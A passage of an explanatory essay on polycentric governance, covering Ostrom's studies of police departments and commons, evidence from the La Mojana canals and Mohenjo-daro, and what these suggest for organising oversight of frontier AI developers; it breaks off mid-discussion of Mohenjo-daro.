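# Polycentric governance in early societies and the oversight of frontier AI

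## What is being compared with what?

In August 2026 Jasmine Vieri, an archaeologist at the University of Cambridge, and colleagues argued that farmers in northern Colombia had most likely built a network of canals and raised fields without rulers to direct them. The network covers some 500,000 hectares of the La Mojana lowlands, and scholars had traditionally assumed that powerful chiefs ordered the work, according to Popular Archaeology's *No bosses, no problem!*. People thinking about how to control artificial intelligence may see a precedent here. If farmers could build and run such a network without a central authority, perhaps many separate bodies, rather than one regulator with all the power, could oversee the companies that develop the most powerful AI models.

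Polycentric governance, the idea that connects canals to AI, is rule by many formally independent centres of decision that take account of one another under some shared rules. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom developed it from the 1960s onward in studies of American cities and water supplies, and later of irrigation systems, fisheries and forests around the world. Elinor Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for the work on shared resources. Using ancient canals as a model for AI oversight requires combining this research with archaeology, but the two fields use similar words for different things.

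### The definition of 1961

The concept of polycentric governance began in an argument about American suburbs. A metropolitan area in 1960 usually had no government of its own. Counties, cities, special districts and state and federal agencies each governed parts of it, and reformers described the result as "organized chaos". They wanted one government for the whole metropolis, an ideal known as "Gargantua".

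Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, replied that there might be order in the chaos. They used "polycentric" for a political system with "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". The law determines whether the centres are formally independent, but an observer has to find out case by case whether they also behave as a system. They do so to the extent that they compete with each other, make contracts and cooperate, or settle their conflicts through a central mechanism.

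Lakewood, a new housing development in Los Angeles County, was an early example. *A Role for Cooperatives in Managing and Governing Common Pool Resources* (Allen, 2013) describes how the City of Long Beach wanted to annex Lakewood, but the residents incorporated as a small city instead. The new city decided which services it wanted, such as policing, fire protection and road repair, and bought them under contract from the much larger county.

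Ostrom and colleagues held that different services suit different scales of government, and they did not side with small governments against large ones. They also accepted that competition and collaboration among governments can do harm, and that the area as a whole may then need some central decision-making. A polycentric system can therefore include a court, a coordinating council or a body that sets common rules, as long as no single body has final authority over everything.

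Eleven years later Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, admitted that the original paper had seriously neglected the shared rules. He took this element from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who described the parts of a polycentric order as adjusting to each other within a general system of rules. Ostrom contrasted this with a monocentric system, in which one office or decision-making body makes, enforces and changes the law, and has the final monopoly on legitimate force. In a polycentric system many bodies hold limited powers of that sort in their own right, and none has the monopoly. Real systems can mix the two.

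Ostrom gave three conditions for a polycentric system to perform efficiently: the units of government match the scale of the effects they deal with, they cooperate on joint tasks that benefit them all, and they have some means of settling conflicts among themselves. Counting regulators does not show whether any of these conditions is met.

### Fragmentation, decentralisation and branch offices

A fragmented system, like a polycentric one, has many authorities, but they do not take account of one another. Heikkila, Villamayor-Tomas and Garrick (2018), in *Bringing Polycentric Systems into Focus for Environmental Governance*, distinguish the two by whether the authorities coordinate. Authorities in a single region may manage the coastal fishery in a fragmented way and the water supply in a polycentric way, and over time they may bring the two together.

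Blomquist and Schröder, in *Seeing Polycentrically*, place polycentric governance and an uncoordinated mess at opposite ends of a spectrum. To place a case on it, they suggest asking what each centre does, whether centres that do the same thing serve the same people or different areas, and whether another centre can step in if one fails. They expect the centres to differ in function and level, because people have little reason to create and maintain identical copies of an organisation.

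Decentralisation is a looser idea than polycentricity. A society is decentralised when no one centre makes the main decisions for the whole. A valley of villages that each dig their own ditches and ignore their neighbours would be decentralised but not polycentric.

In public administration, the word is also used for a head office that passes some of its powers down. Allen excludes this from polycentricity. A centre that has given out some authority can presumably take it back, whereas a polycentric system is "un-centralized" to begin with. A national AI agency with ten regional offices would make decisions in ten places, but it would still have one centre if its director could overrule or close any of the offices.

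The concept of polycentric governance risks being stretched to fit everything, because purely centralised and purely decentralised systems hardly exist in practice. Heikkila and colleagues raise the objection that all governance might therefore be polycentric. They reject it, but they also want researchers to measure how polycentric a system is instead of classifying it as polycentric or not. Ancient societies call for the same care, because almost any of them will show a polycentric trait or two, and that means little unless we know how many independent centres there were and what they decided.

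### Five properties that come apart

Popular accounts of societies "without bosses" tend to merge five properties.

| Property | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Differences in wealth and rank are small | What form the government takes |
| Stateless | There is no permanent government with officials and a monopoly on legitimate force | Whether chiefs rule |
| Decentralised | No one centre makes the main decisions for the whole | Whether the parts coordinate at all |
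| Collectively governed | Rulers or institutions share power, and ordinary people have a say | Whether there is one centre or many |
| Polycentric | Many formally independent centres take account of one another under shared rules | Whether ordinary people have a say in any of them |

Statelessness is the easiest to misread. Vieri's team points out that there is no evidence of states in the La Mojana area, but the older view was that chiefs ruled there, and a chiefdom can be hierarchical without being a state. A state doesn't rule out polycentricity either, since the Ostroms' first cases were all in the United States.

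Archaeologists now have a measure of collective governance. In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) scored 31 past polities, some at more than one date, on how concentrated power was and how far the population could take part in government. They asked, for instance, whether the palace or largest elite house was more than five times the size of an average home, and whether there were open plazas where many people could gather. They measured population, levels of hierarchy and economic inequality separately, so they could test how each related to the form of rule. A polity can score as collective on this measure and still have a strong central administration.

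On most large questions, the citizens of classical Athens shared power widely but exercised it centrally. Feinman and colleagues use the city's council buildings to illustrate more collective rule. Thousands of male citizens could attend and vote on war and alliances, but they did so in a single assembly for the whole city-state. Athens was not entirely monocentric, since local districts ran some of their own affairs and popular courts could strike down the assembly's decrees. It was also a state, and far from egalitarian, since women, resident foreigners and a large enslaved population had no vote.

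An excavator who finds houses of similar size and no palace has evidence about wealth, and perhaps about rulers. It is much harder to find evidence of how many independent authorities there were and how they dealt with each other.

### Frontier AI and its oversight

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, summarise a contract or help plan a chemistry experiment, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. A model that counts as frontier one year may not the next.

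Overseeing these models involves six tasks. Overseers set standards for developers, for example on which dangers to test for. They test the models and monitor both models and companies over time. They decide whether a developer may release a model, respond when something goes wrong, and penalize companies that break the rules.

One body could do all six tasks, but it doesn't have to. Lakewood chose its services and left the county to supply them. Similarly, a government can require a safety test and leave the testing to an assessor, an outside body that examines a developer's models or safety practices. Someone might reasonably want many assessors but only one authority that can block a release, so whether to have one regulator or many is a separate question for each task.

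The comparison also depends on whether the single regulator is national or international. A single regulator is one body with final authority over a field. A national one would have that authority over frontier AI in one country. If every country set one up, there would be nearly two hundred, and their dealings with each other might be polycentric, fragmented or something in between. An international regulator would have authority over all of them, and over developers wherever they work. Objections to one kind may not apply to the other. If an international regulator made a bad rule, no developer anywhere could work under a better one, whereas a national regulator's bad rule would apply only in its own country, at least legally.

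Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, already calls AI governance polycentric because responsibilities overlap and no single entity has ultimate authority over all collective decisions. This shows that there is no single world regulator, but the Ostroms' fuller definition also requires the many bodies to adjust to each other under shared rules. Gasser's evidence of such adjustment is mostly about how officials and lawmakers exchange ideas through conferences, working groups and joint projects on standards. That is some evidence of adjustment, but officials can borrow ideas from each other and still enforce incompatible rules.

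Having many overseers also carries risks, one of which appears when the 1961 concept is applied to a different setting. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies how AI agents govern themselves rather than the oversight of AI companies. In its simulations, each of 30 agents could stay independent or join a group whose leader might exploit its members, and structures with several centres repeatedly formed and broke up. In the model, the prospect of losing members restrains a leader as long as the group is not too large. The same freedom to leave could do damage if AI developers had it, because a developer that can choose its overseer has a reason to pick the most lenient one, a practice known as regulator shopping.

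Several overseers can also fail together. If five assessors rely on the same faulty test, all five will pass the same dangerous model. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several safeguards fail at once.

### The argument in four steps

The case for treating early societies as a model for AI oversight goes like this:

1. Some early societies managed complex works without a centre.
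2. They did so by polycentric means.
3. Those means were robust: they kept working for a long time and through shocks.
4. Frontier AI is similar enough to those works for the means to carry over.

The conclusion is that many bodies, rather than one regulator, should oversee frontier AI. The four steps support only the weaker claim that many overseers could do the job. Showing that they would do it better than a single regulator also requires comparing the two.

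The argument can fail at any step. On step 1, Vieri says in 404 Media's *No Bosses* that massive works such as La Mojana's are "compatible with" community-driven organisation, which is a weaker claim than that communities organised them. Even if communities did organise them, each may have worked alone, or all may have answered to one assembly, and step 2 fails in either case. Step 3 can fail because a canal system can stay in use for a thousand years while the people who maintain it change their form of government several times.

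Step 4 is the longest jump. Elinor Ostrom drew her eight "design principles" from long-lasting institutions that manage common-pool resources, such as irrigation water, which are hard to fence off and which one person's use reduces for others. Many of the institutions that manage larger resources are nested, meaning that local bodies govern themselves within larger bodies that handle what the local ones cannot. An AI model may not resemble irrigation water in the ways that matter, and a handful of very large companies may not resemble a community of farmers. Writers can pass over such differences. Innovators Magazine's *Why cooperation scales better than we think*, for example, moves from La Mojana to open-source software and community energy projects within a sentence, without discussing whether the canal builders and the programmers faced the same kind of problem.

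Polycentric oversight of AI could still be the right choice if the comparison failed at any of these points, or even if every claim about the early societies were false. The Ostroms built their theory on Californian water agencies and American cities, and a defender of polycentric oversight can appeal to that research, or to features of AI itself, without relying on evidence from early societies.

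## What did Ostrom find about governing without a single centre?

The reformers who wanted one government for each American metropolis also wanted far fewer police forces, and by the early 1970s national commissions were proposing to cut the number of police agencies in metropolitan areas, in some plans by as much as 90 percent. They assumed that large departments would give better service for less money. Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker (1976) pointed out in *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* that none of the major proposals cited evidence for this. By then, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University had spent several years collecting evidence on the question.

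### Small and large police departments

*Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) describes the first comparison, in Indianapolis. Three small cities, each with 12,000 to 16,000 residents and 18 to 25 police officers, bordered districts that the Indianapolis police served with a force of more than 1,100. The researchers paired each city with an adjacent district so that all six areas were white, middle-class and full of single-family houses. They asked residents what crimes they had suffered, whether the police had helped, how fast officers came and how good the service was.

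The large department did no better than the small ones on any measure. People in the small cities suffered less crime and got help more often and sooner. They also paid more for policing, about $12.76 per person compared with an estimated $10.72 in the Indianapolis districts, so the study did not settle which kind of department was more efficient.

Colleagues repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville and got similar results. Small and large departments there stopped local people at almost the same rate, which counts against the idea that small departments win approval by being lenient with residents. In the Chicago area, Ostrom and Whitaker compared two poor Black villages with three similar neighbourhoods inside the city. Chicago spent about 14 times as much per head on policing as the villages did, yet residents of the city neighbourhoods reported no better experiences and gave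 their police somewhat lower ratings.

A larger study of 44 neighbourhoods in St. Louis had more mixed results. The table shows the percentage of neighbourhoods that did better than the average on each measure.

| Measure | Up to 10 officers (9 neighbourhoods) | 11 to 76 officers (24) | 436 or 2,200 officers (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer residents were victims of crime | 78 | 42 | 45 |
| More residents got help from the police | 33 | 67 | 36 |
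| Fewer residents knew someone the police had mistreated | 44 | 46 | 63 |
| More residents said the police respond very rapidly | 33 | 79 | 9 |
| More residents rated the police as outstanding | 44 | 67 | 9 |

In St. Louis, medium-sized departments did best on help and speed, and the largest did best on mistreatment. In *Beyond Markets and States*, her Nobel lecture, Ostrom (2009) said that her team had not found a single large department that outperformed smaller ones "in regard to multiple indicators". The St. Louis figures are consistent with that statement only because it refers to multiple indicators, since the largest departments did best on one of the three.

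These comparisons have two weaknesses as evidence for polycentric governance. People who choose to live in a small self-governing town may differ from their neighbours across the boundary in ways that matching on income and housing doesn't capture. The comparisons also test the size of a department, whereas polycentricity concerns how many independent departments there are and how they deal with each other. Ostrom and Parks reanalysed a national survey to study the effect of the number of police jurisdictions, and the result depended on how they counted them. Contrary to what the reformers expected, areas with more jurisdictions per 100,000 residents did not have worse or costlier service, but the results for the absolute number of jurisdictions gave the reformers' view some support, especially on cost.

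### Which services gain from scale

The team next mapped policing in 80 metropolitan areas, leaving out the very largest and any that crossed a state line. In these areas 1,454 agencies patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated crimes. Only 83 agencies analysed evidence in a crime laboratory, and nearly half of those were state agencies.

In *Police Consolidation and Economies-of-Scale*, Elinor Ostrom (1976) argued that operating on a larger scale should lower the cost of crime laboratory work but not of patrol. A crime laboratory needs expensive equipment, so each analysis costs less as the laboratory does more of them, and even a whole metropolitan area may not have enough cases to keep one busy. Patrol needs little equipment, and departments spend 80 to 90 percent of their budgets on staff, so serving more people means hiring more officers and then more layers of supervisors. Patrol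 officers also depend on residents' cooperation, which Ostrom thought people in small communities were more willing to give.

Ostrom expected basic training, and perhaps detention, to benefit from scale as laboratories do. Homicide detectives need many cases to become skilled. Fighting organised crime requires very large agencies, often state or federal ones, because a metropolitan area is too small a base. Much of this was theoretical, and she admitted she had seen no study of how laboratory costs vary with size.

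*Patterns of metropolitan policing*, the project's full report, found that about 70 percent of police agencies ran their own radio communications, though neighbours often shared frequencies. Yet in her Nobel lecture Ostrom reported that metropolitan areas got more output from the same resources when many agencies worked directly with the public and only a few handled radio and laboratory work. So the police research supports dividing some tasks among many agencies and pooling others, even within a single field.

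The many agencies also took account of one another, as the 1961 definition of a polycentric system requires. Some small towns patrolled their own streets from eight in the morning until midnight and left the rest of the night to the county sheriff. State police patrolled the freeways, and local police the other roads. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help outside their own territory. After allowing for such arrangements, Ostrom and colleagues found very little real duplication.

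Small departments also assigned a larger share of their officers to patrol, from nearly all in departments with ten or fewer officers to 56 percent in those with more than 150. But in *Policing Metropolitan America* (1977) the team warned against concluding that small departments protect people better, because nobody had yet shown what the extra patrols achieved.

### Hardin's pasture

Police departments have a government behind them, but Ostrom's better-known research examined whether people can govern a shared resource when no government runs it for them. The biologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that they can't. If ten herders share a pasture, an extra cow might be worth 100 to its owner but do 150 worth of damage to the grass, which all ten bear equally. The owner gains 100 and loses 15, so adding the cow leaves the owner 85 better off and the group as a whole 50 worse off. Every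 herder has the same incentive to add cows, and together they ruin the pasture. Many readers concluded that a shared resource needs either a private owner or a government to control it.

Hardin's pasture was open to anyone and had no rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) summarises Ostrom's reply, which was that most real commons have members and the members have rules. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and found enough detail to compare 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well. Ostrom's lecture gives two conflicting figures for the share of government-run systems that performed well, 40 percent and seven out of 12, which is 58 percent. Later research in Nepal is stronger evidence. It eventually covered 229 irrigation systems, and the farmer-run ones again did better. An earlier analysis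 there, which allowed for differences in the environment, had found that farmer-run systems grew more crops, kept their canals in better repair and got more water to the farmers at the far end.

Ostrom first hoped to find the specific rules that made systems succeed. The cases contained 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take or do, but none worked everywhere. She looked instead for more general features that the long-lasting systems shared and the failures lacked. These became the eight "design principles" of her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. The name has misled people, because the farmers had not designed anything from a list, and Ostrom later thought "best practices" might have been clearer.

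### The eight principles on Valencia's canals

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, have managed shared water for close to a thousand years. Associations of irrigators divide up the water within each canal. Above them is a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, which has met on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral for at least five centuries, according to the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. The principles are easier to follow on a canal than in the abstract:

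1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it begins and ends. In Valencia the right to water belongs to particular plots of land, so farmers know which of their neighbours may open a gate.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people contribute in proportion to what they get. On a canal, a farmer who takes more water should do or pay for more of the upkeep, and the rules for a wet spring may be wrong for a dry summer.
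3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them. Valencia's irrigators elect the officers who run their canal.
4. The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them. Each Valencian association checks on its own members.
5. Penalties start small and rise for repeat offenders. A farmer who waters out of turn once pays little, and one who keeps doing it pays much more.
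6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply nearby. The Valencia court hears cases aloud, without lawyers, and decides on the spot.
7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules. Spanish law recognises the water court, so a farmer who loses there cannot dismiss the ruling as the opinion of some neighbours.
8. Where the resource is part of something larger, governance has several layers. Valencia's canals all draw on one river, the Turia, and the court takes the disputes that a single canal can't settle for itself.

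The court's judges are the elected heads of the canals, so the upper layer is made up of people from the lower one. It adds common rules and a place to settle conflicts without taking over the daily division of water. This is close to what Vincent Ostrom meant by shared rules among independent centres.

### Why monitoring and small fines can work

Suppose that an hour of water out of turn is worth €10 to a farmer, who keeps that benefit even if caught. The farmer gains by cheating if €10 is more than the fine multiplied by the chance of being seen. If a visiting inspector would notice one theft in 16, the fine has to be above €160 to deter it. If the next farmer in line is standing at the gate and notices half of all thefts, a fine above €20 is enough. Watching takes the neighbour little effort, because the neighbour is already there waiting for the water.

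In her lecture, Ostrom described an experiment in rural Colombia. Villagers who depended on natural resources decided in each round how much time to spend harvesting from an imaginary forest. In five villages, they could discuss the decision face to face. In five others, the experimenters imposed the limit that would have been best for the group and inspected each person with a probability of one in 16. The villagers with the imposed limit harvested more than those who had talked.

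The fifth principle seems to conflict with this arithmetic, because a small first fine doesn't deter anyone. Suppose the first fine is €5 and the second €40, and the neighbour still notices half of all thefts. The first theft is profitable, since it brings €10 and the expected fine is only €2.50. On average, a determined cheat will have taken water twice by the time of the first fine, for a net gain of €15. Each further theft brings €10 but carries an expected fine of €20, so it makes sense to stop. The association has lost little, and it has avoided ruining a farmer who misread the schedule or had a crop dying in the field.

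Everyone else also learns from the small fine that somebody is watching. Ostrom assumed that people cooperate conditionally, keeping to a rule as long as they believe that most others do. Even an honest farmer who suspects that the neighbours are stealing water will probably start stealing too.

Penalties can also be overused. When Ostrom and her colleagues let participants in laboratory experiments pay to fine each other, the participants did it so much that the cost cancelled much of the benefit. The groups that did best were able to talk first and chose to set up their own penalty system. They earned about 90 percent of the best possible return after subtracting the fines. In the field, a study of 178 groups of forest users found that forests were denser where users monitored more, whether or not the group had a formal organisation.

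### How well do the principles hold up?

In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom reported that two-thirds of over 100 studies had confirmed that robust systems follow most of the design principles and failed ones don't. She relied on a working paper, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), which covered 112 studies. The published version, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), kept 91. The reviewers scored each study from one (strongly against the principles) to five (strongly in favour). The average was 3.73, but nine purely theoretical papers averaged only 2.33, so the empirical studies supported the principles more strongly.

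The same team then checked 77 individual cases to see whether each principle was present where management had succeeded and absent where it had failed. They split three of the principles in two, which made 11. Each had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. The link with success was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level for every principle except the eighth, governance in several layers, which was significant only at the 10 percent level. This weaker result matters for polycentric governance because the eighth principle is the one closest to it.

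Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) reported in *Explaining success and failure in the commons* that a single principle predicts little by itself. They recoded 69 of the same cases, 39 successes and 30 failures, using a stricter definition of success that also required the absence of serious conflict. Successful cases had 8.7 of the 11 principles on average, and failures had 4.3. Among cases with fewer than six principles, 30 percent of the irrigation systems, 20 percent of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded.

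The useful combinations of principles varied with the resource. Clear membership mattered most for resources that move, such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for forests and water in canals. Rules that fit local conditions and a fair proportion between what people put in and what they take out were important everywhere. But Baggio and colleagues had complete information on only 27 cases, so they tested how much their results changed if they counted principles with missing data as present or as absent.

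Researchers wrote about places that interested them, and reviewers searched for studies that bore on the principles, so the cases are not a random sample. The second team reused the first team's cases, so its results are not independent confirmation. A visitor impressed by a thriving fishery may describe its rules more fully than a visitor to a failed one. Causation could also run the other way, because a community that already gets on well can more easily hire guards and agree on fines. The evidence makes it hard to maintain that users of a commons always need an owner or a government, but it doesn't show how often groups that try to govern themselves succeed. Ostrom herself said that many had "struggled and failed".

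### What many centres need, and what can go wrong

Most of these cases concern one community and its resource, but getting many centres to work as a system takes more. In 2019, Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby built on ideas like Vincent Ostrom's three conditions in a model that separates what makes a system polycentric from what makes it work well, so a system can meet the definition and still govern badly. Their conditions for working well include general rules that apply across the system, links between levels so that centres can learn from each other, and ways to hold the centres to account.

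The need to coordinate is an obvious drawback of having many centres. One metropolitan area in the police study had 91 agencies serving the public directly. If every pair had required its own agreement, they would have needed 4,095 agreements. Shared laboratories, county sheriffs who covered for small towns and state laws on chasing suspects across boundaries made most of these unnecessary. Ostrom also doubted that mergers solve the problem. She had seen large departments where officers in one division would not share information with those in another, and she knew of no evidence that coordination was better inside large agencies than among separate ones. Her observations are a good reply to the claim that many centres always coordinate worse. They are less reassuring about kinds of emergency that none of the centres has met before, since the police had had years to work out who covered which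 road.

Critics also worry that when several bodies share a task, each can blame the others for a failure, and the public may not know whom to hold to account. Most police departments in the 80 areas seemed to know which services they were responsible for, but residents may not have. Ostrom's better answer was that when there is only one agency, the officers who receive a complaint about bribes may be taking bribes themselves, whereas when there are several, an outsider can investigate.

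*Community policing on American Indian reservations* objects that policing at any level can serve private interests, or suffer from bureaucratic incentives and short-term thinking. It adds that Ostrom's earliest work did not make clear why neighbourhood policing should do better. Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks had suggested reasons in 1977, such as more contact between officers and residents, but only as hypotheses to test.

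The objection about unequal power is harder to answer. From the 1980s American police forces adopted "community policing", which was supposed to bring officers closer to residents, but later research found it generally ineffective. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) attributes this to strategic interplay between federal, state and local law enforcement. On this account the failures don't refute the studies of the 1970s, because local departments were no longer responding mainly to local people. But this concedes to the critics that a town's police can be independent in law and still take their priorities from whoever pays for their equipment.

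Ostrom's eight principles give only limited help in binding the strongest member of a group. The seventh protects users from a government that wants to overrule them, and the third gives most users a say in the rules. Neither ensures that the strongest member will accept a ruling against it, or that the others can bear the consequences of imposing one.

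## Did early societies build and run large works without central administration?

Ostrom's researchers could learn who had dug a canal and who settled quarrels over its water by asking the farmers. Archaeologists have to answer the same questions from earth, brick and broken pots, often without any readable texts. For much of the twentieth century, many of them inferred strong rulers wherever they found large waterworks.

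### Wittfogel's hydraulic society

Karl Wittfogel, a German-American historian of China, gave this rule its best-known defence in *Oriental Despotism* (1957). He argued that because water is heavy and runs to the lowest point, one farmer can dig a ditch from a stream but can't control a big river. That takes dams, embankments and long canals, which need many workers at once. Somebody has to call them up, feed them, tell them where to dig and punish those who stay at home. He thought that whoever ran such a workforce would also use it to build roads and fortresses, and that no other group would be strong enough to resist. He called the result "hydraulic society" and found it in Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and China, among other places.

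Wittfogel expected despotism only from large works managed by the government, and he put small-scale irrigation by local farmers in a separate category. His thesis therefore depends on the claim that beyond some size, people cannot organise the work among themselves.

Critics soon questioned the history. In 1959 the anthropologist Edmund Leach pointed out that one of the great irrigation systems of Sri Lanka had taken about 1,400 years to build. A network that generations of people built piece by piece can look like a single design, even though nobody had to command the whole workforce. Robert McCormick Adams surveyed ancient settlements and canals in southern Iraq and concluded that the first cities relied on fairly small, local irrigation. The largest canals came later, when states already existed. If Adams was right, Mesopotamia's rulers did not emerge because of canals, though building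 the largest canals may still have required a ruler.

### The labour estimate from La Mojana

According to *Camellones*, an article on the Polish science news site KopalniaWiedzy.pl, researchers applied Wittfogel's label to the Zenú, who built the fields of La Mojana. The Zenú dug canals, piled the soil between them into ridges called camellones, and planted crops on top. The canals spread the water out in heavy rain and released it slowly in the dry months. People lived on earth platforms above flood level.

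In a study published in *Communications Sustainability*, Vieri and colleagues set out to measure how much work this had taken. They used satellite images and lidar, which measures ground height with a laser, to map 500 hectares in the municipality of San Marcos. The area contained 1,601 ridges and 63 housing platforms. When the ridges were new, their tops stood about 1.4 metres above the bottoms of the canals. From these dimensions, the team could calculate how much earth the builders had moved.

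The team estimated the labour required using observations from Lake Titicaca, in the Andes, where three people with traditional ploughs could move about three cubic metres of earth an hour. The largest ridge in the block is about half a kilometre long and contains some 2,000 cubic metres of earth. KopalniaWiedzy.pl reports that a family of five would have needed 78 to 156 days to build it, or 390 to 780 person-days. A workforce of 800 could have finished it within a day. According to 404 Media, some of the smaller ridges would have taken a single family only a few days.

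The team estimated from excavations and the housing platforms that about 1,600 people lived in the block, and assumed that half of them worked, which gives the figure of 800 workers. They considered this assumption cautious because men, women and probably children traditionally take part in subsistence farming.

Reports differ on the time needed for the whole block. In the Cambridge press release that Popular Archaeology published, Vieri put it at less than two months, or around half of a dry season. 404 Media gives "under six weeks", and KopalniaWiedzy.pl gives two to six weeks. The three figures are compatible, and the last is the most precise. The team also estimated the work needed to rebuild everything once a generation. Two to six weeks of work spread over 25 years is between half a day and two days a year for each worker, close to the "couple of days" in The Past's *Ancient answers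 to climate crises*.

The estimate would have to be very wrong to put the work beyond the reach of the people who lived there. They may have worked more slowly than it assumes, because the soils of La Mojana are heavy clay, the builders had no metal shovels, and nobody has proved that they had wooden ones. At half the assumed speed, the block would have taken four to 12 weeks, which still fits into one dry season. If, in addition, only 400 people worked, it would have taken eight to 24 weeks, or two dry seasons at most.

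### From one block to a thousand

The estimate is a good answer to Wittfogel's claim about size, at least for this block, but it does not show who organised the digging. A chief could have ordered the same 800 people to dig for the same six weeks, and the ridges would look no different. Archaeology Magazine's *Pre-Hispanic Farmers Built Vast Canal Network in Colombia* (2026) goes too far in reporting that archaeologists "have determined" that cooperating family groups built and maintained the network. The Past concludes more cautiously that the works "did not necessarily require top-down control".

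The layout of the block gives further, but mixed, evidence. The team sorted the ridges into four types, from long ones that led water between settlements and reservoirs to short ones that single families could have built for their own crops. Clusters of households, each coordinating work in its own neighbourhood, could have produced this pattern. But the routes that water, goods and people could take met around the largest platforms, in the southwest of the block. The researchers think these platforms were centres of social, economic or ritual life. They may have been meeting places, or an important family may have lived there.

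There are signs of rank elsewhere in the region. The Colombian Institute of Anthropology and History (ICANH), where one of Vieri's co-authors works, reviewed the evidence in a draft plan for protecting the site, *Plan de Manejo Arqueológico del Sistema Hidráulico Prehispánico* (2026). People buried their dead in mounds whose size varied with the dead person's rank, and some graves contained gold. Spanish writers later described three great Zenú chiefdoms. One of them, Panzenú, supplied food to the others and lay along the San Jorge River, which runs through the canal area.

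The Spanish accounts are weak evidence about the canal builders. The draft dates the last stage of the earthworks to the late twelfth century, more than four centuries before the chronicler Pedro Simón wrote in 1625. His story of the three chiefdoms was a legend about "demons" who had once ruled them. The people who lived in La Mojana from the fourteenth century built no canals or platforms, and historians are unsure how they were related to the chiefdoms.

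The graves are stronger evidence of social rank, but people of high rank don't necessarily run a society's canals. Gerardo Reichel-Dolmatoff, a pioneer of Colombian archaeology, accepted that the grave goods showed social differences but doubted that a centralised power had driven the waterworks. More recently, the archaeologist Rojas objected that the concentrations of people in the San Jorge basin do not match the areas of farm production. The usual model, in which a chief collects and redistributes the surplus, predicts that they would. ICANH's draft, which predates the labour study, leaves the question of whether chiefs or households were responsible for the waterworks to future research.

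All this concerns how a few hundred families might have built one block. Vieri's team mapped 500 hectares, a thousandth of the 500,000 that earlier archaeologists projected for the whole network. The block can't be typical in every respect. The team estimates that it had 320 people per square kilometre, and at that density the whole network would have held 1.6 million people, which is hardly believable. Either most of the area was much emptier than San Marcos or people used different parts of it at different times.

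Some canals were also too long to fit within one block. Those running at right angles to the old course of the San Jorge were up to four kilometres long, according to ICANH, whereas a square of 500 hectares is about 2.2 kilometres across. Farmers at one end of such a canal could have flooded or dried out the fields of people they rarely met. Nobody has yet found evidence showing whether they dealt with this through an agreement, a council, a shared custom or a chief, or simply fought over it.

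Slow construction would have made the problem easier. ICANH's draft describes people settling the region and adding canals and ridges gradually, sometimes building house platforms on top of canals that no longer worked. This resembles Leach's account of Sri Lanka. A newcomer can add a canal to an existing network without knowing the overall plan, as long as the neighbours agree.

Modern farmers have tried the technique on a small scale. Since 2012 an association of about 30 people near the lower Sinú River, in the same part of Colombia, has rebuilt six hectares of ridges and canals, which benefit around 100 people. The Past reports that during floods and droughts the community had usable land and water when its neighbours did not. The project shows that a small group can build and run such fields without an official in charge, but at this scale everyone involved can quickly meet to discuss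 problems such as a blocked canal.

### Mohenjo-daro

A city is a harder test, because thousands of strangers have to share its streets and drains. Mohenjo-daro, in what is now Pakistan, was the largest city of the Indus civilisation and flourished between about 2600 and 1900 BC. It had perhaps 40,000 inhabitants at its peak, according to The Past's *Mohenjo-daro*, yet archaeologists have found no lavish tombs, no statues of rulers and no building that they agree was a palace.

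Excavators have found a great deal of public engineering. The streets followed a grid, and Nautilus' *The Ancient Roots of Sewer Socialism* (2026) reports that all houses had access to the drains that ran along them. Builders across the Indus region used bricks with a height, width and length in the ratio 1:2:4, and traders used standard weights. Older accounts took this uniformity as a sign of strict central rule. Excavators named a small soapstone bust of a bearded man the "Priest-King", although nothing about it identifies him as a priest or a king.

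In the 2021 article *Killing the Priest-King*, Adam Green, an archaeologist at the University of York, argued that archaeologists should stop assuming such rulers existed. Green relies partly on the lack of evidence for them, but also on positive evidence. National Geographic's *Did this ancient society thrive without elites?* reports that beads and bangles, which usually indicate wealth, turned up in many ordinary homes, as did carved stone seals, which people used to protect goods and to trade. In Mesopotamia such seals were more often concentrated in temples and palaces. If many households in Mohenjo-daro could seal their own goods, one palace probably didn't control all the trade.

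In 2026 Green, Iqtedar Alam and Cameron Petrie calculated Gini coefficients for the sizes of houses in Mohenjo-daro. These run from zero, when all houses are the same size, towards one, when a single house has almost all the floor area. The overall coefficient for 309 excavated houses was 0.44, compared with 0.86 for Knossos in Bronze Age Crete and 0.75 for the Maya city of Palenque (Nield, 2026, *'Lesson For Modern Societies'*). The coefficient fell as Mohenjo-daro grew richer, and in the later years it reached a level typical of early farming villages. Historians had generally expected the opposite, according to the University of York's *Study reveals one of world's first cities prospered as wealth-gap shrank* (2026).

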